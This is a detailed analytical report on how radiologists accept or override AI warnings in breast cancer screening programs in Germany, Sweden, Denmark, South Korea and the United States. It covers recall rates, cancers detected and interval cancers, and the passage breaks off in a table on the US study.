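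Radiologists could also override the AI in advance by choosing the usual software, which showed no warnings. In the control group, 3,140 scans scored high enough for a warning that no radiologist saw. If these scans had led to diagnoses at the same rate as high-scoring scans in the AI group, the warnings would have led to about 160 cancer diagnoses, although the readers will have found some of those cancers unaided. To measure how often clinicians override an AI, a program should therefore also record when they decline to use it.

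### What happened to the women whose warnings were rejected

Eisemann and colleagues deferred assessing the rejected warnings to a follow-up of two to three years. German women have a screening mammogram every two years, so the last women in the study were due back by February 2025. No follow-up results appear to have been published by early December 2026. Vara's *PRAIM*, the company's own account of the study, repeats the original findings and includes no follow-up results.

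About 1% of the women recalled despite a normal tag had cancer. If the 1,692 women whose warnings did not lead to a recall had cancer at the same rate, there would be about 18 cancers among them. There were probably more, because their scores were in the top 1.5%, and even a group of that size cleared by both Norwegian readers would have about nine cancers by the end of the next screening round. If so, clinicians were recalling women with little sign of cancer while dismissing others at higher risk.

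Recalling all 1,692 might still be a bad policy, because it would have raised the AI group's recalls by about 15% and some of the later cancers would not have been detectable at the time. Vara's *AI-based prevention of interval cancers in a national mammography screening program* summarizes Danalyn Byng and colleagues' review of 2,396 German interval cancers. Reviewers judged that radiologists had missed 374 of them (16%) and that another 468 (20%) had shown minimal signs on the earlier mammogram.

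The PRAIM researchers should report separately on the 1,156 warnings that radiologists rejected alone and the 536 that the consensus meeting turned down. If most of the later cancers are in the first group, a program could send every warning to the meeting. That would roughly double the warnings the meeting discusses but add less than 4% to its total caseload in the AI group. If most are in the second group, sending more cases to the same meeting would help little.

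German programs are already using the software while these questions remain open. Vara's *Autonomous AI for European Breast Screening* reports that it reaches more than half of the national screening program. The company now also markets a mode that works without a radiologist. Eisemann and colleagues had only simulated that use, for scans tagged normal.

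## Southern Sweden: the MASAI randomised trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), led from Lund University, enrolled almost 106,000 women in Malmö, Lund, Landskrona and Trelleborg between April 2021 and December 2022. It randomly assigned half to ordinary double reading and half to screening in which a single radiologist working with an AI read most scans. Random assignment avoided a problem in the German PRAIM study, where radiologists chose which scans to read with the AI and the results depended heavily on how the researchers corrected for those choices. The Swedish Cancer Society and public bodies paid for MASAI.

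### What the score decided and what the readers decided

The AI was Transpara, which the Gelsenkirchen unit used as a third reader. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how its score, from 1 to 10, determined the way radiologists read each scan:

| AI score | Readers | Suspicious areas marked | Special instruction |
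|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | No | None |
| 8–9 | One | Yes | None |
| 10 | Two | Yes | None |
| 10, highest 1% of all scans | Two | Yes | Recall, except for obvious false positives |

The AI determined only how many people read a scan. BiotechHunter's *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)*, a copy of the trial's registration, states that the readers decide whether to recall a woman, as in ordinary screening. Whatever her AI score, they could clear her or recall her, for example because she had reported a lump.

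In MASAI, readers referred a case to consensus only if they found it difficult, and two radiologists then reassessed it and decided together. In Stockholm and Norway, a single flag was enough to send a case to a consensus meeting. When a MASAI scan had two readers, the second could see the first one's assessment, which is normal practice in the region.

Readers saw the AI's score before they opened the images, but they were supposed to turn on its marks only after reading the scan without them. Most of the programs in earlier sections hid the AI's output from first readers to avoid automation bias, but Lång and colleagues wanted some bias. People searching for something rare tend to miss it, and the researchers hoped to reduce missed cancers because a radiologist who knows that a scan is high-risk may look harder and recall more readily. They also hoped for fewer false alarms, since a radiologist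 may be slower to recall a woman for a harmless spot if the scan is known to be low-risk.

### The three published analyses

The first analysis was a safety check on the first 80,033 women. The researchers could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had been as low as 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5. The rate was 6.1, far above that limit, but the limit was so low that the trial could have passed the check even with a large fall in detection.

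*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) then reported recalls and cancers for the whole trial, which had 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the control group. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the cancers that appeared in the two years after screening.

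| | With AI | Double reading | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000, first 80,033 women | 6.1 | 5.1 | 1.2 (1.0–1.5) |
| Cancers found per 1,000, whole trial | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Women recalled | 2.1% | 1.9% | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| PPV of recall | 30.5% | 25.5% | 1.19 (1.04–1.37) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
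| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | – |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | – |

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group (338 against 262), with only seven more false alarms (772 against 765) and 44% fewer readings by radiologists. Of the extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ. Of the extra invasive cancers, 33 were grade 1 tumors, the slowest-growing kind. But the AI group also had 21 more invasive cancers of subtypes with a poorer outlook, and both groups had the same small number of low-grade ductal carcinomas in situ.

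### What the interval-cancer result means

The trial was mainly a non-inferiority test, designed to check that using fewer readers did not lead to many more interval cancers. The researchers decided in advance to accept the new arrangement if the data ruled out an increase of more than 20%, a margin that took the saving in radiologists' time into account. A 20% increase would mean about one more interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened.

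The confidence interval for the ratio ends at 1.18, just inside the limit of 1.20. The true effect could plausibly be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial makes a large increase unlikely, but it does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The observed 12% reduction comes from 82 interval cancers against 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless reports the reduction as a finding, and Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI and Interval Breast Cancer*, writes of "significant decreases".

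The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger, but the increase comes mostly from more cancers being found at screening. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, which was 338 of 420 in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the control group. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

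Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers at the start, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group by the end of the two years. Some of those 65 probably have counterparts in the control group that will be found at a later screen. Others may be cancers that would never have caused harm, and chance may account for a few. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion* that none of the three analyses had overdiagnosis or breast cancer deaths as an endpoint.

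### How often readers turned down a high score

Neither the 2023 nor the 2025 paper reports an override rate. But Lång and colleagues list recalls and cancers by AI score for the 39,996 women in the AI group at the first analysis, so the rate can be calculated. The software failed to process the scans of 306 of these women, who therefore had no score; five were recalled, and none had cancer.

| AI score | Women | Recalled | Not recalled | Cancers found | PPV of recall |
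|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, highest 1% | 490 | 189 | 301 (61%) | 136 | 72% |
| Other 10s | 2,385 | 227 | 2,158 (90%) | 72 | 32% |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 181 | 6,170 (97%) | 30 | 17% |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 259 | 30,205 (99%) | 6 | 2% |

If a score of 10 counts as an AI flag, clinicians overrode 2,459 of 2,875 flags, or 86%. They were instructed to recall women with the highest 1% of scores, but overrode 61% of those flags. The share was the same in the whole trial, where Hernström and colleagues report that readers recalled 38.9% of the 655 women with the highest scores and did not recall the other 400.

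The exception for obvious false positives therefore covered most of the cases. Perhaps the AI often gave its highest scores to scars or other features that an experienced reader can explain at once, or perhaps readers interpreted "obvious" broadly. Unlike the Aberdeen study, the two papers do not give reasons for the dismissals. They also do not separate decisions by readers from those made at consensus meetings.

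Most of the dismissals must have been right, at least for the next two years. The whole AI group had only 82 interval cancers, so even if all of them had been among the 400 dismissed women with the highest scores, the readers would have been right about roughly four in five of those women. The real figure is certainly higher, because many interval cancers occur in women with lower scores. In earlier studies of the same version of Transpara, about 45% of interval cancers had a score of 10. At that rate, about 37 of the 82 would have been among the roughly 3,250 women in the whole trial who scored 10 and were not recalled. Recalling all these women would have nearly quadrupled the number of recalls, adding almost 90 for each of those cancers. The estimate leaves out cancers found at the next screening round, some of which an earlier recall might also have found.

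Hernström and colleagues conclude from the low recall rate among high scores that radiologists need to have the final decision. This is convincing for a score of 10 as a whole, but that threshold was meant to decide which scans get a second reader, not to recall women automatically. The case for leaving the decision to radiologists is less clear for the highest-scoring 1%. At the first analysis, recalling all 490 women in this group would have raised the AI group's recall rate from 2.2% to 2.9%, still well below Norway's 4.1%. At least 28% of the 490 had cancer, compared with 25% of the women recalled in the control group, but that 28% includes the 136 cancers that readers found anyway. The value of removing the override depends on how many of the 301 women who were not recalled had cancer, and the first two papers came out before the follow-up that could help to answer this.

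A comparison with Gelsenkirchen shows how much the override rate depends on a program's own standards. Clinicians there recalled 35% of the women whom Transpara scored 10, compared with 14% in MASAI. Yet screening found similar numbers of cancers per 1,000 such women, 83 in Gelsenkirchen and 72 in MASAI. The Swedish program recalls far fewer women in general and starts screening at 40, when cancer is rarer, so the two groups of women differ. But Sweden's higher override rate did not come with a correspondingly large loss of cancers found at screening.

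### Did the readers come to trust the AI more?

The gain in cancers found was 20% at the first analysis and 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to use the AI better and trusted it more as they saw which recalled women had cancer. Subtracting the first analysis from the final totals gives a gain of about 57% among the women who joined later, though the numbers are small enough that the rise from 20% could be due to chance.

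Readers recalled 189 of the first 490 women with scores in the highest 1% (39%) and about 66 of the next 165 (40%). If growing trust were the reason, the share recalled should have risen more. Readers might still have become more willing to follow the AI's marks on other scans, but the 2025 paper does not give recalls by score for those.

### Recalls that went against a low score

Readers recalled 259 women with scores of 1–7 and found six cancers among them, or one for every 43 recalls. Without these recalls, the AI group at the first analysis would have had 41% fewer false alarms and 2.5% fewer detected cancers. In Germany, readers found one cancer for every 95 recalls of women whose scans Vara's AI had tagged normal.

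Symptoms, rather than disagreement with the AI about the images, accounted for 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores of 1–9, but only 11 of the 416 among women who scored 10.

The count of six cancers in this group is also not independent of the AI, because the readers knew it had rated these scans low-risk and some may have looked less carefully as a result. Lång and colleagues argue that the AI did not cause harmful automation bias, because the false-positive rate did not change. But that rate can only show whether readers followed the AI too readily when it flagged a scan. If a low score wrongly reassured a reader, the reader would miss a cancer that would appear later as an interval or next-round cancer. The 2026 result is more relevant to that risk and makes a large increase in missed cancers unlikely for the group as a whole.

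### Why random assignment cannot isolate the overrides

Women were randomly assigned to the AI group, so the 29% increase in cancers found is very likely an effect of how the screening program read their scans. In that group, most scans had one reader instead of two, readers saw the AI's scores and marks, and they had a special instruction for the highest scores. The increase is the effect of this whole arrangement, including the readers' overrides of the AI.

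The trial cannot show whether the AI group would have done better if readers had dismissed more or fewer of the highest scores, because it did not randomise overrides. Readers recalled the high-scoring women whose scans looked worst to them and dismissed the others, so the two sets of women differed from the start. The control group doesn't help, because its readers had no AI to override.

A trial could test this by randomising the override. Whenever readers wanted to dismiss a scan in the highest 1%, a computer could choose at random whether their decision stood or the woman was recalled anyway. With 400 such dismissals, about 200 women would have further tests. If 5% of them had cancer, doctors would find around ten cancers that the readers would have dismissed. The women would have to agree to a possible recall that their radiologists thought unnecessary, but for most, a recall would mean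 some extra imaging and a worrying wait.

The radiologists also knew which group each scan was in. The same 16 people read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read. This kept differences in skill between the groups small. But if working with the AI changed how they read scans without it, the control group would no longer show exactly how they would have read had they never used it.

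### Running the AI on the control group

The researchers did not run the AI on the control group's scans during the trial. In early 2026, Lång said the team was now doing so, according to Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* (the headline reverses the result). They want to test whether the AI reduced both false alarms among low-risk scans and missed cancers among high-risk ones. No results appear to have been published by early December 2026.

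This analysis could show how often the AI's advice changes radiologists' decisions and how often they override it. Since the women were assigned at random, those who score 10 in the control group should closely resemble those who scored 10 in the AI group. Both had two readers. The main difference is that readers in the AI group knew the score, could see the AI's marks and were told to recall the highest 1%. Suppose readers recalled 10% of women with a score of 10 in the control group and 14% in the AI group. The AI's advice would then have changed the decision for about four women in every 100, and radiologists would have cleared most of the remaining 86 even without seeing the AI's assessment.

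For scores of 1–9, the comparison will be harder to interpret because the number of readers also differed. False alarms could fall because the low score reassured the reader, or because there was one fewer reader who might ask for a recall.

The analysis will show the average effect of the AI's advice, but even for the highest scores it won't show whether a particular dismissal was a mistake. The team is also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible on the original scans. Comparing the visible ones with the AI's scores and marks would show how many the AI had flagged and the readers had dismissed.

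### When one person can dismiss the AI's mark

In the programs covered so far, at least two people usually had to agree to dismiss an AI flag. The main exceptions were Vara's warnings and the single reviewers in Hungary, though a second radiologist still read every scan in both cases. In MASAI, 92% of scans had a single reader, similar to Copenhagen's routine screening. That reader could dismiss the AI's marks alone, and a colleague gave an opinion only if the reader asked.

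This matters little for scores of 1–7, where cancers were very rare and the software showed no marks. It matters more for scores of 8–9, where readers found 4.7 cancers per 1,000 women, nearly the same as the 5.1 per 1,000 in the control group. These women had roughly average risk, but one fewer radiologist read their mammograms. In Norway, one of the two readers had scored 23% of the cancers found at screening as normal. If single readers in MASAI missed the same share, they would have missed about nine cancers in addition to the 30 they found. The AI's marks should have reduced that number, but only if the readers took them seriously.

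A second reading for everyone with a score of 8–9 would have used about a sixth of the readings that the new arrangement saved. Transpara also scores each area it marks, so a program could use fewer readings by asking for a second opinion only when a reader wants to dismiss a high-scoring mark.

Lång and colleagues had worried that radiologists reading alone would send many more cases to a consensus meeting, either from anxiety or to discuss the AI's marks. In the whole trial, the share of cases sent to a meeting was almost the same in both groups, 3.8% with AI and 3.7% without. This kept the workload down, but also meant that when a single reader dismissed an AI mark, usually no second person reviewed the decision.

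Single reading also removes a routine check on the readers. When two people read every scan, a program can count how often each misses a cancer that the other catches. Lång and colleagues warn that reliance on the AI could grow if trials show it to be safe, and this count would be one of the first places a program could notice that. Wendie Berg and Stamatia Destounis, two of the radiologists Hall interviewed, also caution that the trial covered only one round of screening.

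Many Swedish regions have nevertheless started introducing AI-supported screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Where most scans have one reader, a region could look for wrongly dismissed marks by having a second radiologist reread a sample of the dismissed scans.

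## Copenhagen: routine use with one reader for low-risk scans

The Capital Region of Denmark, which includes Copenhagen, introduced AI into its routine breast screening on 18 November 2021, while the MASAI trial was still enrolling women in Sweden. Both used Transpara and gave low-scoring scans one reader instead of two. But Copenhagen had no control group, so researchers can only compare women screened with the AI to women screened before its introduction.

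### How the region divided the reading

In *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region* (2026), Ilse Vejborg, who heads the region's screening program, reports that the region first ran the AI on 114,421 old examinations. Reading alone, and set to catch as many cancers as the radiologists had, the AI would have raised 5,825 false alarms, compared with the radiologists' 2,107. In a second simulation, the AI decided only the lowest- and highest-scoring cases by itself, which reduced false alarms by 25%, with a sensitivity of 69.7% instead of 70.8%.

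The region chose a more cautious arrangement, in which a radiologist reads every scan and no score leads directly to recall. It mainly wanted to save radiologists' time without making the results worse.

One of 19 senior breast radiologists reads each low-score scan alone. Two readers assess each of the other scans, without knowing each other's opinion. At first, a low score meant up to 5 on Transpara's ten-point scale, but on 3 May 2022 the region raised the limit to 7. Over the first 13 months, 67% of scans had a single reader.

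The AI's score appears in radiologists' viewing software at the end of the examination. When two people read a scan, they can also use the AI's marks on suspicious areas.

The program counts the AI as the first reader of a low-risk scan and the radiologist as the second. If the radiologist finds the scan suspicious, that counts as a disagreement, and the case goes on a list for consensus. According to the University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital*, two radiologists then discuss the case or ask a third to help decide. One radiologist can therefore clear a low-risk scan alone but apparently can't recall the woman without consulting a colleague, whereas in MASAI a single reader could do either.

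### Fewer recalls and more cancers

*Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, 2024) compared women aged 50 to 69 screened before and after the change.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | October 2020 – 17 November 2021 | 18 November 2021 – 17 October 2022 |
| Women screened | 60,751 | 58,246 |
| Recalled | 3.09% | 2.46% |
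| False alarms | 2.39% | 1.63% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| PPV of recall | 22.6% | 33.6% |
| Share of cancers that were invasive | 84.9% | 79.6% |
| Median time since last screen | 845 days | 993 days |

Recalls fell by 20.5%. Readings fell by 33.5% because the design gave 66.9% of scans one reading instead of two. Total reading time may have fallen by less, since low-risk scans are probably quicker to read than others.

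Fewer recalls also save time. Vejborg estimates that one recall appointment takes as much work as 30 to 50 single readings. By that estimate, avoiding roughly 370 recalls saved the region the work of 11,000 to 18,000 readings, on top of the 38,977 it saved directly.

About half of the extra cancers were in situ. The rate of invasive cancers rose from 5.9 to 6.6 per 1,000 women, which could be due to chance. Lauritzen and colleagues followed the women for at least 180 days, long enough to confirm a cancer after a recall. But this is too short to count the cancers that screening missed, according to an editorial quoted in RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*.

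### An unusual year for comparison

The region's recall rate was unusually high in the year before AI. RKKP's *Dansk Kvalitetsdatabase for Mammografiscreening Årsrapport 2024* (2024), the national quality report on Danish screening, gives a recall rate of 2.46% for the previous screening round, the same rate that Lauritzen and colleagues found with AI. The rate of false alarms with AI was a third lower than in the year before AI, but only about a tenth lower than in that previous round.

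Around the time it introduced AI, the region also merged the breast radiology departments of two hospitals, moved them and rebuilt the premises. These changes and the introduction of AI delayed many invitations. Only 13% of women in that round received their next invitation on time, compared with 96% in the round before. Needing fewer readings did not clear the backlog quickly. In 2022, 26% of women got their results within ten working days, down from 66% in 2021.

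Comparing regions helps to test whether recalls were falling anyway. In RKKP's unaudited yearly figures, the Capital Region's recall rate fell from 3.0% in 2021 to 2.4% in 2022, while the rate in the rest of Denmark stayed at about 2.3%, so a national trend does not explain the fall. But a region's recall rate can change this much without AI. In neighboring Zealand, the rate fell from 2.6% to 1.9% between two screening rounds, and de Vries and colleagues describe AI as being in routine use in only one Danish region.

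RKKP suggests that Zealand's lower recall rate may be linked to a rise in its interval cancers. Cancers that appeared in the first year after a negative screen rose from 10.4% to 14.5% of the combined total of these and screen-detected cancers. RKKP does not consider this alarming, but fewer recalls are not always an improvement.

The delays also make it harder to interpret the rise in cancers found. Women in the AI group had waited about five months longer since their last screen, which gave cancers more time to grow. To check this, Vejborg compared women who had waited for similar lengths of time:

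| Time since last screen | Cancers per 1,000 before AI (95% confidence interval) | Cancers per 1,000 with AI (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00–2.33 years | 7.3 (6.3–8.4) | 10.3 (4.5–16.1) |
| 2.33–2.66 years | 6.4 (5.3–7.5) | 9.6 (7.7–11.5) |
| 2.66–3.00 years | 6.6 (0.8–12.5) | 7.7 (6.8–8.7) |

The middle row suggests that longer waits were not the only cause. But most women in the AI group are in the bottom row, which has too few women from before AI for a useful comparison.

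RKKP's yearly figures are another reason for caution because, if they are right, most of the rise in cancer detection came before the AI. The region's detection rate, calculated from those figures, was 6.6 cancers per 1,000 women in 2020, 8.3 in 2021 and 8.2 in 2022, but the region began using AI only in the last six weeks of 2021. The figures include some older women with a previous breast cancer, and they are hard to reconcile with the lower rate that Lauritzen and colleagues report for much of the same period.

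A randomised trial avoids these problems because delays, building work and changes of staff affect both groups equally. In the MASAI trial, Gommers and colleagues found a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. The trial supports Copenhagen's rise in cancers found but not its fall in false alarms. Copenhagen had more false alarms to remove because it started with a higher recall rate, but the region's return to its usual recall rate may explain much of the fall.

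### How a "likely normal" label could reduce recalls

Removing a reader can reduce recalls even if the AI has no influence on the one who remains. Suppose two radiologists read 10,000 low-risk scans and each flags 200 women, including 40 whom both flag. They send 360 women to a consensus meeting, 320 with one flag and 40 with two. Before AI, radiologists at Norwegian consensus meetings recalled 25% of women whom one reader had flagged and 77% of those whom both had. At those rates, they would recall about 111 of the 360 women. If only one of the two radiologists read the scans, and judged each exactly as before, 200 women would go to consensus with one flag each and 50 would be recalled, fewer than half as many.

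The label may also reassure people, as the MASAI researchers hoped it would when a scan showed only a harmless spot. In Copenhagen, it could affect both the radiologist reading the scan and the colleagues at the consensus discussion. In *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, Lång, Dustler and colleagues (2020) expected the scores to influence radiologists this way. A laboratory study, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found that AI support reduced false alarms but lowered the share of cancers caught from 81% to 75%.

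Lång and colleagues' data from Malmö give a rough idea of the combined effect. Two radiologists there read each scan without seeing its AI score, and they recalled 59 of the 5,082 women with scores up to 5 (1.2%). In Copenhagen, radiologists recalled 0.40% of low-risk women. The radiologists and the software version were different, so only a large gap like this one is informative.

The best evidence from Copenhagen comes from May 2022, when the maximum score for reading a scan with a single reader rose from 5 to 7. The recall rate was 2.72% before the change and 2.29% after it. The region was already using AI, so the introduction of AI cannot explain this second fall. More single reading probably contributed, though recalls may also have been returning to their usual level.

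Overall recall rates cannot be used to separate the effect of having one reader from the effect of the label, because the same scans had both. The region's records could help, because scans scoring 6 or 7 had two readers until 3 May 2022 and one afterwards, while those scoring up to 5 had one reader throughout. If recalls fell sharply after that date for scans scoring 6 or 7 but stayed level for the lower scores, the likely cause would be the switch to one reader rather than drift.

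To measure reassurance separately, the region would have to keep the number of readers the same and vary what they know. For example, it could hide the scores on randomly chosen days and mix low-risk scans with others, so that radiologists could not guess which scans were low-risk. If they sent more low-risk women to consensus on those days, the label had been discouraging them from doing so.

### When radiologists overruled a low score

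Vejborg's figures run to the end of 2022 and cover 53,438 low-risk scans. Radiologists overruled the AI and recalled 215 women (0.40%), 14 of whom had cancer. That is one cancer for every 15 recalls, compared with one for every 43 after a low score in MASAI and one for every 95 after a normal tag in Germany. The need for consensus in Copenhagen may have filtered out weaker cases for recall. The programs also define low risk differently, and some of MASAI's recalls were for symptoms.

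All 14 cancers were new or had changed since the woman's previous mammogram. The AI did not use those earlier images. In Aberdeen, earlier images mostly helped reviewers dismiss AI flags, but in Copenhagen they also helped radiologists find cancers in scans the AI had rated low-risk.

The 14 cancers are firmer evidence about overrides than the fall in recalls is, because counting them does not require a comparison with the year before. They show that radiologists sometimes had good reason to disagree with a low score, but the count excludes cancers that a radiologist overlooked after seeing a low score.

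It is harder to say how often radiologists dismissed high scores. They recalled 6.65% of the women whose scans had two readers, but the other 93.35% is not an override rate, because most of these scores only meant that the scan needed a second reader. In one clear example of a dismissal from RSNA, the AI gave a 67-year-old woman's scan the top score of 10 because of calcium in an artery, and scored the marked area at 85 out of 100. Both radiologists recognized the calcium as harmless, and she was not recalled.

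### The follow-up on interval cancers

A later analysis by Lauritzen and colleagues covers 270,974 women, of whom 156,151 had AI-supported screening.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Sensitivity | 69.7% | 73.3% |
| Two-year interval cancer ratio | 30.3% | 26.7% |
| Specificity | 97.9% | 98.3% |

The interval cancer ratio is the share of all the cancers counted that screening did not find. This equals 100% minus the sensitivity, so the two rows show the same result. The difference was barely statistically significant (P = 0.049).

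If all the figures cover the same women, they imply about 2.8 interval cancers per 1,000 women in both periods, so the ratio fell because screening found more cancers. Sensitivity rose in MASAI mainly for the same reason. Earlier detection and overdiagnosis are again both plausible explanations for the extra cancers, because those found with AI included more luminal A cancers, which tend to grow slowly. Longer waits between screens may also have contributed.

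The result is still reassuring about single reading. About two-thirds of scans had one reader instead of two, and there is no sign that interval cancers became more common overall. If the "likely normal" label had caused radiologists to overlook many cancers, interval cancers should have increased, unless better reading of high-risk scans offset the misses. Counting interval cancers separately for low-risk and high-risk scans would show whether this happened. Running the AI on scans from before November 2021 would provide a comparison group of low-scoring women whose scans had two readers.

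EMJ reported after the first study that Lauritzen's team planned to measure the separate effects of sorting scans by score, showing radiologists the AI's output, and giving them access to patients' earlier mammograms. The later analysis gives the effect of all the changes together.

### Research from southern Denmark

The Danish Health Authority recommended in 2022 that AI replace the first reader if it proved efficient, according to AuntMinnie's *AI shows promise as first reader in breast cancer screening*. Mohammad Talal Elhakim and colleagues in the Region of Southern Denmark tested this with Transpara on 257,671 mammograms from 2014 to 2018. RSNA's *Easing Workload Pressures While Maintaining Cancer Detection Accuracy* reports that replacing one reader with AI, or using AI for triage, could greatly reduce radiologists' work without reducing the number of cancers found.

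These were simulations on old mammograms, so they cannot show how radiologists would respond to the AI's scores.

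## South Korea and the United States: programs with a single reader

In South Korea and the United States, one radiologist usually reads each screening mammogram and decides alone whether to recall the woman. If that radiologist dismisses an AI flag, no colleague reads the scan and no consensus meeting discusses it. A missed cancer can go undetected until the woman notices a symptom or returns for her next screen, normally after two years in South Korea and one in the United States. AI can also help more in these countries, because there is no second reader to catch a cancer the first misses.

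Two large studies differed in what happened when a single radiologist overrode the AI. In the Korean study, the radiologist's decision was final. In the American study, a second radiologist reviewed the scan whenever the first had cleared it but the AI had rated it highly suspicious.

### Korean radiologists before and after seeing the AI

Chang, Ryu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)* (2025), followed 24,543 women aged 40 or over who attended six university hospitals between February 2021 and December 2022. A breast specialist with more than ten years' experience read each mammogram without AI and recorded a decision that could not be changed later. The AI's score and marks then appeared automatically, and the same radiologist recorded a second decision, which determined whether the woman was recalled. The AI, Lunit's Insight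 MMG, was also used in the Stockholm trial. It flagged every mammogram that scored at least 10 out of 100.

| | Recalls | Cancers found | False alarms | PPV of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist before seeing the AI | 1,100 | 123 | 977 | 11.2% |
| Radiologist after seeing the AI | 1,113 | 140 | 973 | 12.6% |
| AI alone | 1,535 | 128 | 1,407 | 8.3% |

The radiologists found 14% more cancers after seeing the AI's results, with no significant change in recalls. The last row is hypothetical, since nobody recalled a woman based on the AI's result alone. The AI would have found about as many cancers as the radiologists did without it, but with 44% more false alarms. This may be partly because only the radiologists could compare each scan with earlier mammograms.

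In one case, a radiologist first scored a scan as benign. The AI then gave a spot in the left breast a score of 75, and the radiologist changed the decision to a recall. A biopsy found ductal carcinoma in situ that had just begun to invade the surrounding tissue.

Recording both decisions removes most of the problems that complicated the German and Danish results, because the same person reads the same scan both times. But the radiologists knew they would get a second look, so they may have been less careful the first time. Some might also have spotted a cancer on a second look without AI. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which information changed a radiologist's mind.

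Of the 17 extra cancers, 11 were invasive and six were ductal carcinomas in situ. The radiologists did not find more grade 3 cancers, or more cancers that had spread to the lymph nodes, with the AI than without it. As in MASAI and Gelsenkirchen, many of the extra cancers were therefore kinds that tend to grow slowly.

### How often they changed their minds

After seeing the AI's results, the radiologists recalled 17 more women with cancer but only 13 more women overall, so they must also have withdrawn at least four recalls.

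The true number of changed decisions is probably much higher. Chang and colleagues do not report it, but their confidence intervals allow an estimate, because the width of an interval for paired readings depends on how many decisions changed. If Chang and colleagues calculated the intervals in the usual way, the radiologists changed about 500 decisions, or 2% of the total, adding roughly 260 recalls and withdrawing roughly 250.

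The recall rate held steady, but the AI seems to have led the radiologists to recall some women they had first cleared and clear others they had first recalled. Only the women they recalled in the end would normally have had further tests. If a woman whose recall they withdrew had cancer, it would count for neither reading unless doctors found it some other way, and this omission favors the reading with AI. The bias is probably small. If these women resembled those whom Norwegian consensus meetings dismissed after only one reader had flagged them, about three of the 250 would have a cancer diagnosis within two years, compared with the 17 extra cancers found with AI.

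The radiologists also overrode at least 422 of the AI's 1,535 flags (27%), since they recalled only 1,113 women. The actual override rate must be higher, because some of the women they recalled had no AI flag.

### Cancers that the AI flagged and the radiologist still passed

General radiologists, who do not specialize in breast imaging, do most of the screening in South Korea. Chang and colleagues therefore had five of them read the same scans in a simulation that did not affect anyone's care. The general radiologists found 95 cancers before seeing the AI's results and 120 afterwards, and their recalls rose from 1,548 to 1,690.

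The confidence intervals for each type of cancer also let us work out how often the two groups of radiologists accepted a correct flag. The middle three rows below come from that calculation.

| | Breast specialists | General radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found before seeing the AI | 123 | 95 |
| Flagged by the AI, passed at first | 17 | 37 |
| Flagged by the AI, still passed afterwards | 0 | 10 |
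| Missed by the AI, recalled in the end | 12 | 2 |
| Cancers found after seeing the AI | 140 | 120 |

The specialists seem to have judged very well when to override the AI. They accepted its flags on all 17 cancers that they had first read as normal, dismissed hundreds of its false alarms, and stood by their own findings on 12 cancers that it had missed.

The general radiologists still dismissed about ten cancers that the AI had marked. They also withdrew about three correct recalls. At least two of these were for cancers the AI had not flagged, so the lack of a flag may have wrongly reassured them. Overall, they found eight fewer cancers than the AI alone and recalled 155 more women. Only the difference in recalls is statistically significant, but there is no sign that their overrides improved on the AI.

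Chang and colleagues argue that radiologists should keep the final decision, partly for legal reasons and partly to limit false alarms. Their results support the false-alarm argument only for specialists, who raised 973 false alarms compared with the AI's 1,407. The general radiologists raised 1,570.

The zero in the specialists' column may be too low. Doctors confirmed 148 cancers in these women over at least a year of follow-up, eight more than the specialists found at screening. The calculation implies that the AI detected none of the eight. However, the researchers checked the AI's marks against the areas that radiologists had recalled as well as against the confirmed cancers, so they may not have credited the AI with a cancer that nobody recalled. Other cancers in women whose flags the radiologists dismissed may still be undiagnosed.

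### A second radiologist in the United States

The American study, ASSURE, covered 109 imaging sites in California, Delaware, Maryland and New York. Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*, describe two uses of DeepHealth's software. The first radiologist saw the AI's marks and its rating of the scan on a four-level scale from minimal to high suspicion. If the radiologist decided against recall but the AI's score was above a set threshold, the software sent the scan to a breast imaging specialist chosen by the practice's leaders for experience and past performance.

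A specialist who agreed with the AI discussed the scan with the first radiologist, who could still overrule both the AI and the specialist. The final decision was therefore the first radiologist's, whereas in Aberdeen it was the reviewers'.

Louis and colleagues compared examinations from before and after the sites adopted the software, leaving out a learning period of about two months. All were tomosynthesis scans, which combine X-rays from several angles into a layered image of the breast.

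| | Before | With AI and second review |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2021 – May 2022 | August – December 2022 |
| Examinations | 370,692 | 208,891 |
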